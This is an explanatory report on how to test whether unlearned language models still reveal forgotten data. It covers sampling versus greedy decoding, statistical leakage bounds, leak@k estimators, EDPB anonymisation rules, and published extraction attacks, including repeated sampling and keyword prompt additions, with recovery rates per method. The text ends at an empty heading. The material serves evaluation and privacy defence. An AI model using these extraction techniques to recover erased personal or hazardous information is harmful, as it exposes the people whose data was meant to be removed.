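# Measuring what unlearned language models still reveal, with reworded questions and repeated sampling

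## What does it mean to test whether a model has forgotten?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. In language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the usual targets are personal details, copyrighted text and dangerous technical knowledge. These models learn from enormous collections of web pages, and developers often discover only afterwards that the data included something it should not have. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) trace much of the demand for unlearning to law in *SoK*, a survey of the field. European data protection rules let people request the erasure of their personal data, and the New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training.

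The cleanest way to make a model forget documents is to delete them from its training data and train it again from the beginning. Doing this for every request is too expensive for a model with billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so researchers edit the existing model instead. The obvious way to check whether the edit worked is to ask the model about the material and read its answers. The main difficulty is deciding which questions to ask and how many answers to read before believing the result.

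### The standard: a model that never saw the data

An unlearning experiment starts by splitting the data into a forget set and a retain set. The forget set, often a list of question and answer pairs, is the data whose influence on the model should disappear. The retain set represents what the model should keep.

Ren and colleagues define the goal of unlearning in terms of output distributions. A model's output distribution gives the probability of each answer it could give to a fixed question. The original model has output distribution p₀, a model retrained without the forget set has p*, and the unlearned model has pᵤ. Unlearning then means turning p₀ into the pᵤ that minimises D(pᵤ, p*), where D measures the distance between two distributions. This definition covers both forgetting the forget set and retaining the rest, since the retrained model learned from everything except the forget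 set.

Researchers use the retrained model as the standard because nothing in it can come from the forget set. It will still give some right answers. For example, it will probably answer "French" when asked which language a novelist from Paris writes in, even without any training text about that novelist. Unlearning therefore shouldn't aim for a score of zero. An unlearned model that avoids "French" here is further from p* than one that produces it, and the avoidance may itself reveal that someone removed something. The definition also compares whole distributions, because two models can have the same most likely answer but give different probabilities to the other answers.

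*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) reviewed work up to the middle of 2026 and found no family of methods that matches a model retrained without the forget set. Many methods seem to suppress knowledge, keeping it out of the answers while it stays in the parameters. Whether suppression is enough depends on the purpose, and the two surveys disagree about hazardous knowledge. Ren and colleagues think suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge, while legal duties to delete data may require real removal. Shankar and colleagues think hazardous knowledge also needs real removal, because an attacker with access to the parameters can recover what a method has only suppressed. The question-and-answer tests covered in this report measure only behaviour, so they can prove that a model still has the knowledge but not that the knowledge is gone.

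### How a model turns probabilities into answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a question x and the answer so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer y₁, …, yₘ is the product of these steps:

π(y₁, …, yₘ | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × π(yₘ | y₁, …, yₘ₋₁, x)

The full output distribution is too large to write down. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible twenty-token answers. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) note in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* that the practical way to learn about the distribution is to sample answers from it.

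In an invented example, the forget set contains somebody's door code, 4 1 7, with each digit a single token. After unlearning, a tester asks for the code, and the model's probabilities for the first token are 0.70 for "Not", 0.20 for "4" and 0.10 for "9". After "4", the next token is "1" with probability 0.90, and after "4 1" it is "7" with probability 0.95. At each of these two later steps, one other token has the remaining probability. The probability of the full code is 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 17%.

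Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token. Here it starts with "Not" and gives an answer like "Not on file" every time. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so the answers vary, and about 17 in 100 contain the code. A steep rise like the one from 0.20 to 0.90 in the example also occurs in real models. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) traced the token probabilities of an unlearned model and found that once sampling had produced the first token of a sensitive answer, "1", the tokens that complete it, such as "3" and "years", became much more likely. If unlearning mainly suppresses the start of an answer, the model can still complete the answer once sampling produces that start.

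Two settings control the sampling. Temperature, T, raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution, values above 1 flatten it, and T = 0 means greedy decoding. Top-p keeps only the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p, then rescales those probabilities. In the door code example, the settings have the following effects.

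| Decoding | "Not" comes first | "4" comes first | Full code appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Sampling, T = 1, p = 1 | 70% | 20% | 17% |
| Sampling, T = 0.5, p = 1 | 91% | 7% | 7% |
| Sampling, T = 2, p = 1 | 52% | 28% | 17% |
| Sampling, T = 1, p = 0.8 | 78% | 22% | 22% |
| Sampling, T = 1, p = 0.6 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the temperature barely changes the result, because flattening the probabilities makes the "4" more likely and the two digits after it less likely. A top-p of 0.8 makes the leak more frequent because it removes alternatives to each of the three digits, and a top-p of 0.6 eliminates the leak. The model's parameters are the same in every row. A leakage rate, the probability that one sampled answer to a given question reveals the forgotten information, is therefore specific to the decoding settings, and anyone who can run the model with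 other settings may get a different rate.

### Four test beds and four methods

Most experiments on this subject use a handful of data sets. TOFU, which Maini and colleagues introduced in 2024, contains 20 question and answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors. Since the authors do not exist, the model cannot have learned about them from web pages. Experimenters train a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it unlearn some of them. They can produce a retrained model with little compute by training a fresh copy on only the retain set, the pairs that are not meant to be unlearned.

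The Harry Potter questions stem from a 2023 attempt by Eldan and Russinovich to remove the books from a model. A typical question asks for the names of Harry's best friends. Because this knowledge is real and repeated across the web, a proper retrained model would require a new training run without any of those pages. MUSE-News asks for details from news articles, such as which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland (669). WMDP covers hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity through multiple-choice questions with four options. Its usual score is the share of questions on which the model gives the correct letter the highest value, so random guessing scores about 25%.

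Four unlearning methods recur in these experiments. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training step to make the answers in the forget set less likely. Gradient difference does the same but also trains the model normally on the retain set to preserve its other knowledge. Negative preference optimization (NPO) also makes the forget-set answers less likely, but it makes smaller changes as their probability falls relative to the original model's, which slows the damage that gradient ascent can do to the rest of the model. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) steers the intermediate values that the model computes for forget-set text towards random ones.

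### The usual test and the two things it holds fixed

To check any of these methods, a tester normally takes a question from the forget set in its original wording, has the unlearned model answer it by greedy decoding, and passes the answer to a scorer, which is a rule or a second model that returns a number from 0 (nothing revealed) to 1 (everything revealed). ROUGE-L, for instance, measures word overlap with the reference answer, while an entailment scorer checks whether a reader of the model's answer would conclude that the reference answer is true. The method's result is the average score over the forget set.

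Reisizadeh and colleagues found that evaluations on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP rely almost exclusively on greedy decoding. This makes results repeatable and ensures that differences between methods don't come from random sampling. But the usual test uses only one wording of each question, while real users don't have the forget set in front of them and will ask in their own words. It also checks only one answer per question, although deployed chatbots usually sample from many possible answers. Repeated sampling can reveal answers that greedy decoding misses, and rewording can bring back answers that the original question no longer elicits. In the door code example, the usual test returns a perfect 0, even though one in six sampled answers contains the code.

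### When a small likelihood matters

One in six is a high rate, but much lower rates can matter too. Scholten and colleagues argue that leaking social security numbers, passwords or copyrighted text in a small fraction of samples can be as serious as leaking them in most samples. Volume is part of the reason. At a leakage rate of one in a thousand, a million requests for the same secret produce about a thousand disclosures, none of which can be undone.

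The harm also depends on whether the reader can tell the right answer from the wrong ones. An attacker can check candidate passwords by trying each one. A rights holder can compare the output with the original copyrighted text, and a long verbatim match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Addresses are harder to check. If the model gives the right street once in fifty answers and a different wrong street in each of the others, someone who reads all fifty still does not know where the person lives, unless another source settles it. A leakage rate therefore measures exposure, and showing harm also requires an argument about who is asking and what else they can look up.

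European regulators also put the question in terms of likelihood. In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities, when an AI model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. This matters because the General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to anonymous information. The EDPB replied that December in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Under the opinion, authorities should decide case by case, and a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of somebody extracting personal data directly from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data from queries, "intentionally or not", are both "insignificant". Both assessments must take account of all the means that the developer or another person is reasonably likely to use.

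The board attached no number to "insignificant", but its wording rules some things out. The condition must hold for any person whose data went into the training, so a good average over a forget set is not enough if one person's details come out easily. Unintended disclosure counts, which brings in the ordinary user with an ordinary phrasing and a sampled answer. The board also wanted authorities to treat a passed test as evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered, to consider heavier testing for a public model than for one that only employees can reach, and to look in the developer's documentation for metrics on the likelihood of re-identification. A single greedy answer supplies no such metric. It is either a leak or not, and it gives no estimate of how often a leak would occur. (Even an excellent result on a forget set would not make the whole model anonymous, of course, since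 the set covers only some of the people in the training data.)

The opinion relied on 2014 anonymisation guidance that the board is now replacing. The draft replacement, the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), appeared in July 2026 and keeps the threshold that the likelihood of identifying someone can be above zero but must be insignificant in reality. It now allows the same data to be personal for one party and anonymous for another, following a 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, *EDPS v SRB*, as the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains. By that logic, a model might count as anonymous for users limited to a chat window with fixed settings, but not for someone who holds the parameters.

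The part of the draft most useful to testers concerns inference. The board lists prompting an AI model for new information about a particular person as one way of breaking anonymity. When nobody can trace how an automated system reached its conclusion, the draft proposes producing one version from the full data and another without that person's records, then checking whether the same inference works on both. If it does, the inference rests on knowledge about people in general. This is very nearly the retrained-model standard, applied to one individual. The draft also describes a case similar to the street in fifty answers. An analyst infers the salaries of all employees of a large organisation, gets one right, and cannot tell which. The board does not count that as a breach.

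The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026. The legal definition of personal data that the draft relies on may change as well. SKW Schwarz, a German law firm, noted in July that EU talks on the Digital Omnibus, a legislative package, also touched on this concept.

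## What do many sampled answers show that one answer does not?

As the door code example showed, greedy decoding never produces a secret whose first token ranks second, even if the model would nearly always complete the secret after that token. Sampling sometimes picks that token, and the rest of the secret then usually follows.

### Why the rest of a secret follows its opening

Reisizadeh and colleagues measured this effect on a MUSE-News question about the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, which is £45.50. They drew 500 answers from an unlearned model at temperature 1 with no top-p cutoff. For the answers that contained the price, they averaged the probability the model gave each token of the price. The average was 0.18 for the "4" after the pound sign, 0.64 by the middle of the price, and 0.86 near the end. Only two of the 500 answers contained the price, so these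 averages are based on very little data. Part of the rise would also occur in a model that had never seen the article, because a price that starts with "£45.5" almost has to end in a zero.

Better evidence comes from *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, a 2026 paper on why unlearning fails, which compares two prompts for questions whose answer is an author's name. One prompt is the question alone. The other adds the start of the answer sentence, stopping just before the name. With the second prompt, the unlearned model produced the exact name about 90% of the time at every stage of unlearning. With the question alone, it did so less often throughout. Unlearning had mainly stopped the model from starting the sentence, but the model could still produce the name. A tester who samples many answers doesn't need to know how the sentence begins, because some of the answers will start with a suitable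 opening by chance.

The training objective helps to explain this. Gradient ascent and NPO can make the reference answer unlikely just by sharply lowering the probabilities of its first few tokens. The model may still be able to state the fact in other words. *TULIP* (2026), which compares the answers of several unlearned models, found that gradient difference, NPO and a simplified version of NPO sometimes changed only the format of an answer and kept the fact. Its explanation is that these methods suppress the tokens of the original answer, so a different token early in the response can still lead to the forgotten information.

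A greedy answer can be badly misleading when a model has many ways to reveal the same information. Suppose a model opens its reply with a refusal with probability 0.19, and with each of nine other openings with probability 0.09. All nine lead to the door code in different words. Greedy decoding always produces the refusal, yet 81% of sampled answers disclose the code. The same problem arises in research on how much training text models can reproduce word for word. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) treats greedy decoding as a special case of sampling in which every answer has probability 0 or 1, and argues that it systematically under-counts the text someone could extract.

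Greedy decoding can also overstate how often a model leaks an answer. On the 400 questions of a TOFU forget set, a model unlearned with NPO leaked on 19% under greedy decoding. When Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled from it at temperature 1, those questions leaked only 62% of the time, while the questions that had looked clean leaked 10.7% of the time. The two shifts almost cancelled out, so they barely show in the average over the forget set, which rose from 19.0% to 20.5%. Not all of the new correct answers reflect what the model learned from the forget set. The retrained model never saw that data and can only have been guessing or drawing on other knowledge, but its average doubled in the same comparison, from 8.3% to 16.8%.

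### From sampled answers to a bound

These shifts are visible only if the tester measures each question separately. Scholten and colleagues, who presented their work at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, give a procedure for doing so. The tester fixes one question, one model and one set of decoding settings, and then takes three steps:

1. Draw n answers, Y₁ to Yₙ, independently from the model.
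2. Give each answer a leakage score, Xᵢ = h(Yᵢ), where h is the scorer.
3. Compute from the n scores an upper confidence bound on the quantity of interest, such as the leakage rate.

The third step matters because the share of leaks in a sample can be lower than the true rate. A tester who draws ten answers from a model that leaks 5% of the time will see no leaks in about 60% of tests. The tester therefore chooses an error probability α, such as 0.05 for a 95% bound. If many testers repeated the procedure with this α, at most 5% of them would get a bound below the true value. The formulas work for any output distribution, which is necessary because nobody can write down the model's actual distribution.

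**Yes/no scores.** Suppose the scorer returns only 0 or 1, and S of the n answers leak. If the true leakage rate is p, then S follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934, is the value of p at which a sample with S or fewer leaks would have a probability of exactly α. Any higher rate would make such a clean sample even less likely. In general the bound is

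B(1 − α; S + 1, n − S),

the point below which a beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and n − S has a share 1 − α of its probability. Standard statistical software computes it. When S = 0, simple algebra is enough. The probability that all n answers are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this equal to α gives

p = 1 − α^(1/n).

If 1,024 sampled answers contain no leaks, the 95% upper confidence bound on the leakage rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/1024), or about 0.29%. A single leak among the 1,024 raises the bound to 0.46%. No finite number of clean answers brings it to zero. For large n, the bound after n clean answers is about 3/n, so a tester who wants to rule out a leakage rate of one in a thousand needs about 3,000 clean answers. At the same confidence level, one clean answer rules out only rates above 95%.

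**Graded scores.** Some scorers, such as ROUGE-L, return any value between 0 and 1. The tester may then want to know how often an answer scores above some threshold x. Let F(x) be the true probability of a score of x or less, and Fₙ(x) the share of such scores in the sample. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits how far the sample share can exceed the true probability at any threshold:

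P( supₓ [Fₙ(x) − F(x)] > ε ) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

Here sup stands for the largest gap over all thresholds. Setting the right-hand side equal to α gives ε = √(ln(1/α) / 2n), and the bound follows:

P(X > x) ≤ 1 − Fₙ(x) + ε

With 1,024 answers and 95% confidence, ε is 0.038, so the bound is at least about 3.8% even if every answer scores 0. That is thirteen times the yes/no bound for the same sample.

| Clean answers | Yes/no bound (95%) | Graded bound (95%) |
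| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | no information |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 12% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.2% |

The graded bound is looser because it holds for every threshold at once and adds the same margin to each, even those that no sampled answer exceeds. That margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of answers, so bringing it down to 0.29% would take about 175,000 answers. A tester who cares about a single threshold can get a much tighter bound by choosing that threshold before sampling, counting every answer above it as a leak, and using the yes/no bound.

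**Mean and standard deviation.** The mean of a score between 0 and 1 equals 1 − ∫F(x)dx, with the integral running from 0 to 1, so a limit on F also limits the mean. Scholten and colleagues cut the range into intervals at points 0 = τ₀ < τ₁ < … < τ_K = 1 and use

mean ≤ 1 − Σᵢ (τᵢ₊₁ − τᵢ)(Fₙ(τᵢ) − ε)

where i runs from 0 to K − 1. Within each interval, the formula replaces F by its value at the left end, where it is lowest, and then subtracts ε. Both changes can only raise the result, so it stays a valid upper bound. With narrow intervals, it comes to roughly the sample mean plus ε. Because the method limits the mean from above and below together, it uses ln(2/α) in place of ln(1/α), which makes ε about 0.042 for 1,024 answers. A sample with no leaks at all then gives a bound of 4.2% on the mean. For a yes/no scorer the mean is simply the leakage rate, and the Clopper-Pearson bound of 0.29%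 is far better.

The standard deviation is useful because two models can have the same mean and carry different risks. One model might score 0.2 on every answer because its wording always overlaps a little with the reference, while another scores 0 on four answers out of five and 1 on the fifth. To limit the standard deviation, the method takes each interval of scores and finds the largest squared distance, ηᵢ, between either end of the interval and either end of the range that the mean bounds allow. The variance is then at most

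Σᵢ ηᵢ × P(X falls in interval i)

and the DKW inequality supplies limits for the unknown probabilities. There is a catch for anyone who implements this. The published proof treats the score as a continuous quantity with a density, whereas a real scorer may give an exact 0 to most answers. Unless the first interval includes those zeros, the bound can come out too low.

The expectation-deviation (ED) score gives researchers a quick measure during development, but no guarantee. It is the sample mean plus ρ times the sample standard deviation, and Scholten and colleagues set ρ = 2 in their unlearning experiments. The score rises when a few answers reveal much more than the rest. It isn't a probability, and with a yes/no scorer it can make the worse of two models look better. A model that leaks in half of its answers gets 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, while a model that leaks every time has no variation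 and gets 1.0. The ED score makes more sense for graded scores that vary within a narrow range, as in the TOFU experiments below.

### What the measurements found

Scholten and colleagues applied the yes/no bound to the version of Meta's Llama 2 that Eldan and Russinovich published after trying to remove the Harry Potter books from it. Each test question had a keyword, and an answer containing it counted as a leak. For 38% of the questions, the upper bound on the leakage rate was above 10%, even though the greedy answers suggested that the model had forgotten the books.

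That figure is hard to interpret without the sample size, because an upper bound can be high either because the model leaks often or because the tester drew few answers. The paper's appendix lists the defaults for every experiment as 1,024 answers, a confidence level of 99%, a top-p of 0.9 and a length of 64 tokens per answer. At that confidence level, with 43 answers or fewer per question, the bound would exceed 10% for every question even without a single leak. With 1,024 answers, it exceeds 10% only when roughly 80 or more (about 8%) contain the keyword. A lower bound computed from the same count would put the true rate above about 6%, so the model did produce these keywords regularly.

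There is no model retrained without the Harry Potter books, so nobody knows how often such a model would guess the same keywords. Even so, the result is strong evidence against the greedy test, which had detected no leak on questions where about one sampled answer in twelve, or more, contained the keyword.

In the TOFU experiments, Scholten and colleagues used Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, and scored answers with ROUGE-L. They drew 1,024 answers to a single question from each of several unlearned models, then paired models whose greedy answers had the same score. Within these pairs, the sampled scores had clearly different distributions. In one pair, NPO alone had a considerable risk of high-scoring answers, while NPO combined with a training method that makes answers less varied stayed under a fixed level. The sample mean and standard deviation settled after relatively few answers, but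 tight bounds needed more. At 99% confidence, ε for 1,024 answers is 4.7%, so no model's graded bound could have been lower than that.

They then ran the comparison on the whole TOFU data set, with 10% of it as the forget set. All the figures below are ROUGE-L scores or computed from them, and lower is better.

| Method | Greedy score | Mean of samples | Standard deviation | ED score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
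| RMU | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| Gradient difference | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| NPO | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| NPO with less varied answers | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The sampled means are no higher than the greedy scores, and for RMU the mean is clearly lower. Sampling otherwise barely changes the averages, as in the comparison by Reisizadeh and colleagues, and the methods rank the same by greedy score and by ED score. Sampling does show the spread of the scores. NPO and its less varied version differ by only 0.02 under greedy decoding but by 0.14 on the ED score. These scores are weaker evidence about leaked secrets than the Harry Potter result, because ROUGE-L counts overlapping words whether or not they contain the sensitive fact, so a score of 0.20 doesn't mean that a fifth of the information came out.

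Other groups have since used sampling to attack unlearned models. They report a recovery rate, the share of supposedly forgotten answers that an attack brings back. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), sampling recovered 33.8% of these answers on news articles, 15.3% on the Harry Potter books and 31.3% on WMDP, averaged across six unlearning methods. The rate varied widely between methods. On the news articles, it was 4.8% for RMU and 66.7% for task vectors, a method that trains a copy of the model on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change from the original parameters.

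In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of attack on newer models. On simple questions about a single fact, sampling recovered the following shares of what each method had seemed to remove.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent | 42.4% | 18.0% | 82.6% |
| NPO | 49.2% | 29.8% | 39.0% |
| Task vectors | 32.6% | 15.9% | 32.5% |
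| RMU | 73.5% | 32.1% | 33.7% |
| PALU | 4.0% | 51.8% | 30.3% |
| Attention shifting | 78.1% | 96.0% | 90.8% |

No method resists sampling on all three models. PALU, for example, spreads out the probabilities of an answer's first tokens so that no opening stands out. On Llama, it held the recovery rate to 4.0%, but the model's score on a set of reasoning tasks halved. On the Qwen models, however, sampling recovered about 52% of the answers from the smaller one and 30% from the larger. Flattening the probabilities of the first tokens may give the correct one a chance of being sampled, though the experiment does not test this.

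A recovery rate, unlike a leakage rate, is a share of questions, and it depends on how many answers the attacker draws for each one. It leaves out the questions that the unlearned model still answered under greedy decoding, so a method that removed very little can have a high recovery rate based on a handful of questions. These results confirm that greedy tests miss knowledge across many models and methods, but they do not measure how likely the next answer is to leak.

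### What the guarantee covers

A bound from this procedure applies to the model, question, decoding settings and scorer that the tester fixed at the start. It also requires independent draws and a sample size chosen in advance. A tester who keeps sampling until the bound looks good enough no longer has a 95% guarantee.

Decoding settings can determine whether sampling finds a leak. Suppose that unlearning had lowered the probability of "4" in the door code example to 0.08 and raised that of "Not" to 0.92. With a top-p of 0.9, the model could only sample "Not" at that point, so even a million sampled answers would not reveal the code. The resulting bound on the leak rate would be very low and valid for that setting, but without the top-p cutoff the same model would still disclose the code in about 7% of its answers. The Harry Potter and TOFU experiments used this top-p, so they could not detect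 leaks that depend on tokens outside the most likely 90%.

Even processing prompts in batches rather than one at a time can affect whether a model leaks a secret. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, planted secrets in models and gave each model every prompt from a fixed list, using greedy decoding. They ran the prompts once in batches and once one at a time. For one of the 48 pairs of a secret and a fine-tuned model, the secret leaked in one run but not in the other. Small rounding differences probably caused this, since they can reverse the order of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities.

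For their guarantee, Scholten and colleagues assume that the scorer always judges correctly whether an answer leaks. With a real scorer, the bound limits how often the scorer will report a leak. If the scorer misses half of the leaks, the true rate can be twice the bound.

Computing a 95% bound separately for each question does not give 95% confidence across the whole forget set. If a tester computes 400 such bounds, up to 20 could be expected to fall below the true rates for their questions. The simplest remedy is to divide α by the number of questions. For 400 questions with 1,024 clean answers each, this raises the bound on every question from 0.29% to 0.87%, and the tester can then be 95% confident in all 400 bounds at once. This modest loss of precision allows a much stronger claim, although the test takes about 410,000 answers.

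These results apply only to the questions tested. In the paper that measured recovery on news articles, Harry Potter and WMDP, the experimenters also tried a small change to the prompt. After a question that contained the word "Northern", for example, they added "Your answer should focus on How, Northern." With greedy decoding, additions like this recovered 51.2%, 30.7% and 54.4% of the answers on the three data sets, well above the rates for sampling. The comparison favours the prompts somewhat, since the experimenters chose the keywords by analysing the model before unlearning and tried several combinations. But the additions contained no part of the answer, and they often made the forgotten answer the model's top choice, which could not have been predicted from a low bound on the original question.

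Feng and Stiller calculate how often a partial test misses such prompts. They tested each secret with a list of 4,096 prompts, and 30 pairs of a secret and a model leaked on at least one of them under greedy decoding. A tester who picked 256 prompts at random from each list would miss every leak in an expected 41% of these pairs. If only one prompt on the list leaks, the chance of missing it is 15 in 16, and drawing more answers to the chosen 256 prompts does not lower that chance. Feng and Stiller also prove that no efficient method can certify every prompt for models in general, even under greedy decoding, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. An efficient check exists for some restricted model designs. For other designs, a guarantee over many questions requires either asking all of them or deciding which ones to draw and with what probability.

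## How does the chance of a leak grow with the number of attempts?

A leakage rate describes one answer, but people can ask again. Suppose a question has leakage rate p, and someone asks it k times, each time in a fresh conversation so that the answers are independent. The chance of at least one leak is one minus the chance that all k answers are clean:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a leak, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after a hundred and more than 99.99% after a thousand. This calculation doesn't cover someone who changes the wording or builds on the model's earlier replies.

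### How many attempts a known text takes

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, turned this formula around to ask how many attempts an attacker needs. They studied whether models reproduce their training text when given the start of a passage. They split each passage into an opening, which serves as the prompt, and a target, the text that should follow. The passage is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n independent attempts produce the exact target at least once with probability p or more. In this definition p is the required chance of success. If p_z is the probability that a single attempt produces the target, the condition is 1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ ≥ p, which gives

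n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − p_z)

For p_z = 1% and a 90% chance of success, n is 230.

| Chance per attempt (p_z) | Attempts for a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99.9% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 66 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 6,905 |

A tester who knows the target can compute p_z without sampling. The tester feeds the prompt and the target into the model, reads the probability of each target token given the prompt and the target tokens before it, applies the temperature and any cutoff, and multiplies the results, as in the door code example. This takes one pass through the model, and the same pass works for other decoding settings because temperature and top-p only transform probabilities the model has already computed. Hayes and colleagues checked this method on 250 Wikipedia passages by also generating 1,000 continuations of each, and the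 two methods agreed.

In unlearning tests, this calculation can detect a secret that the model reveals with a probability of one in a million, which a sample of a few hundred answers would almost certainly miss. But it covers only one exact wording. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token text has about 1.6 million variants that differ in one position and more than a trillion that differ in two, and many of them may reveal the same fact. The computed probability is therefore a lower limit on the leakage rate. The calculation also requires access to the token probabilities and a model that writes from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in blanks in a varying order, so Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, had to average the probability over several runs.

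In their main experiments, Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia models on 10,000 emails from the Enron corpus, which was part of the models' training data. They used the first 50 tokens of each email as the prompt and the next 50 as the target, and sampled at temperature 1 from the 40 most likely tokens (top-k sampling). Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the targets from a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, while sampling could extract 9.04% with unlimited attempts. For a user with few attempts, however, the greedy rate overstated the risk. When extraction had to succeed with 99.9% probability, sampling needed about 169 attempts to match the greedy rate.

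Meta's privacy-testing software includes the same measure. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Enron emails with the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. Greedy decoding reproduced 4.5% of the targets exactly. With top-k sampling, 1.4% of the targets had a better than even chance of appearing in a single attempt, but 6.8% had a chance above 1%. Each target in that larger group has a more than 90% chance of appearing at least once in 230 independent attempts.

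Even with many attempts, a model rarely produces a 50-token target by luck. Hayes and colleagues repeated the test with emails that the model had never seen. With 500,000 attempts, the model had a 90% chance of producing the target for only 0.3% of these emails, compared with 4.4% of the training emails. Answers in unlearning tests are often only a word or two long, so a model is much more likely to produce them by luck.

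### leak@k and how to estimate it

Most questions in a forget set have many revealing answers, so a tester has to sample and score them. For this purpose Reisizadeh and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, defined leak@k as the expected score of the most revealing answer among k sampled answers:

leak@k = E[ max(S₁, …, S_k) ]

where S₁ to S_k are the scores of independent answers to the same question. With a yes/no scorer, the maximum is 1 if any answer leaks, so leak@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a graded scorer it also reflects how much the scores vary. Of two models with a mean score of 0.2, one that scores 0.2 every time has a leak@10 of 0.2, and one that scores 1 on a fifth of its answers and 0 on the rest has a leak@10 of 0.89. The measure describes what someone could obtain who can recognise the right answer among the k, as an attacker can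 when checking passwords.

The obvious way to estimate leak@k gives too low a value on average. It divides the number of leaks in a sample by the sample size to estimate p, then puts that estimate into the formula. If 2 of 200 answers leak, the estimated rate is 1%, and leak@64 comes out as 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 0.47. This is too low on average because the method is equivalent to drawing 64 answers from the 200 with replacement, so the same clean answer can be drawn several times in place of new ones.

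The unbiased estimator draws without replacement. Suppose c of the n answers leak. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of the n answers, where C denotes the number of combinations, and C(n − c, k) of these choices contain no leak. The estimate is the share of choices that contain at least one:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

To see why it is unbiased, take any fixed choice of k answers, such as the first k. These are k independent draws from the model, so they are all clean with probability (1 − p)^k. The same holds for every other choice. The share of clean choices is an average over all of them, so its expected value is also (1 − p)^k. In the example, the calculation reduces to

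1 − (136 × 135) / (200 × 199) ≈ 0.54

Programmers already used this estimator for pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem within k attempts. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) credit it to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues.

For graded scores, Reisizadeh and colleagues apply the same count at every threshold and add up the results. With the n scores sorted from lowest to highest, s₁ to sₙ, and s₀ = 0, this gives

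Σⱼ (sⱼ − sⱼ₋₁) × (1 − C(j − 1, k) / C(n, k))

where j runs from 1 to n. The result is simply the average of the highest score over all choices of k answers. If three answers score 0, 0.5 and 1, for example, the three possible pairs have maxima of 0.5, 1 and 1, and the estimate of leak@2 is 0.83.

A simpler method is to draw exactly k answers and take the worst one. This is also unbiased, but much noisier, because with a yes/no scorer each question can only give 0 or 1. The combinatorial estimator draws a larger sample and averages the worst score over every possible choice of k answers from it. For a question with a true leakage rate of 1%, the worst of 64 answers has a standard deviation of 0.50, while the combinatorial estimate from 200 answers has a standard deviation of 0.25. Part of this reduction comes from drawing more answers, since taking three separate batches of 64 from the 200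 answers and averaging their worst scores would already lower the standard deviation to 0.29.

Even 0.25 is a lot of noise for a single question. One leak in 200 answers would have given an estimate of 0.32, and three would have given 0.69. No leaks would have given an estimate of 0 for every k up to 200. But after n answers with no leaks, the upper confidence bound on the chance of a leak in k attempts is 1 − α^(k/n), where 1 − α is the confidence level. For 200 answers, 128 attempts and 95% confidence, that bound is 85%, so an estimated leak@128 of zero on one question is very weak evidence that the question is safe.

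Averaging over a forget set removes most of this noise. Reisizadeh and colleagues repeated their evaluation on TOFU 25 times, and the standard deviation of the average was 0.001 at k = 1 and 0.007 at k = 128. (The paper labels the model in this test as trained with its own method, RULE, but the averages match those of gradient difference.) These standard deviations measure only random variation in the answers. A different set of questions could shift the average by more.

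### Why the average grows slowly

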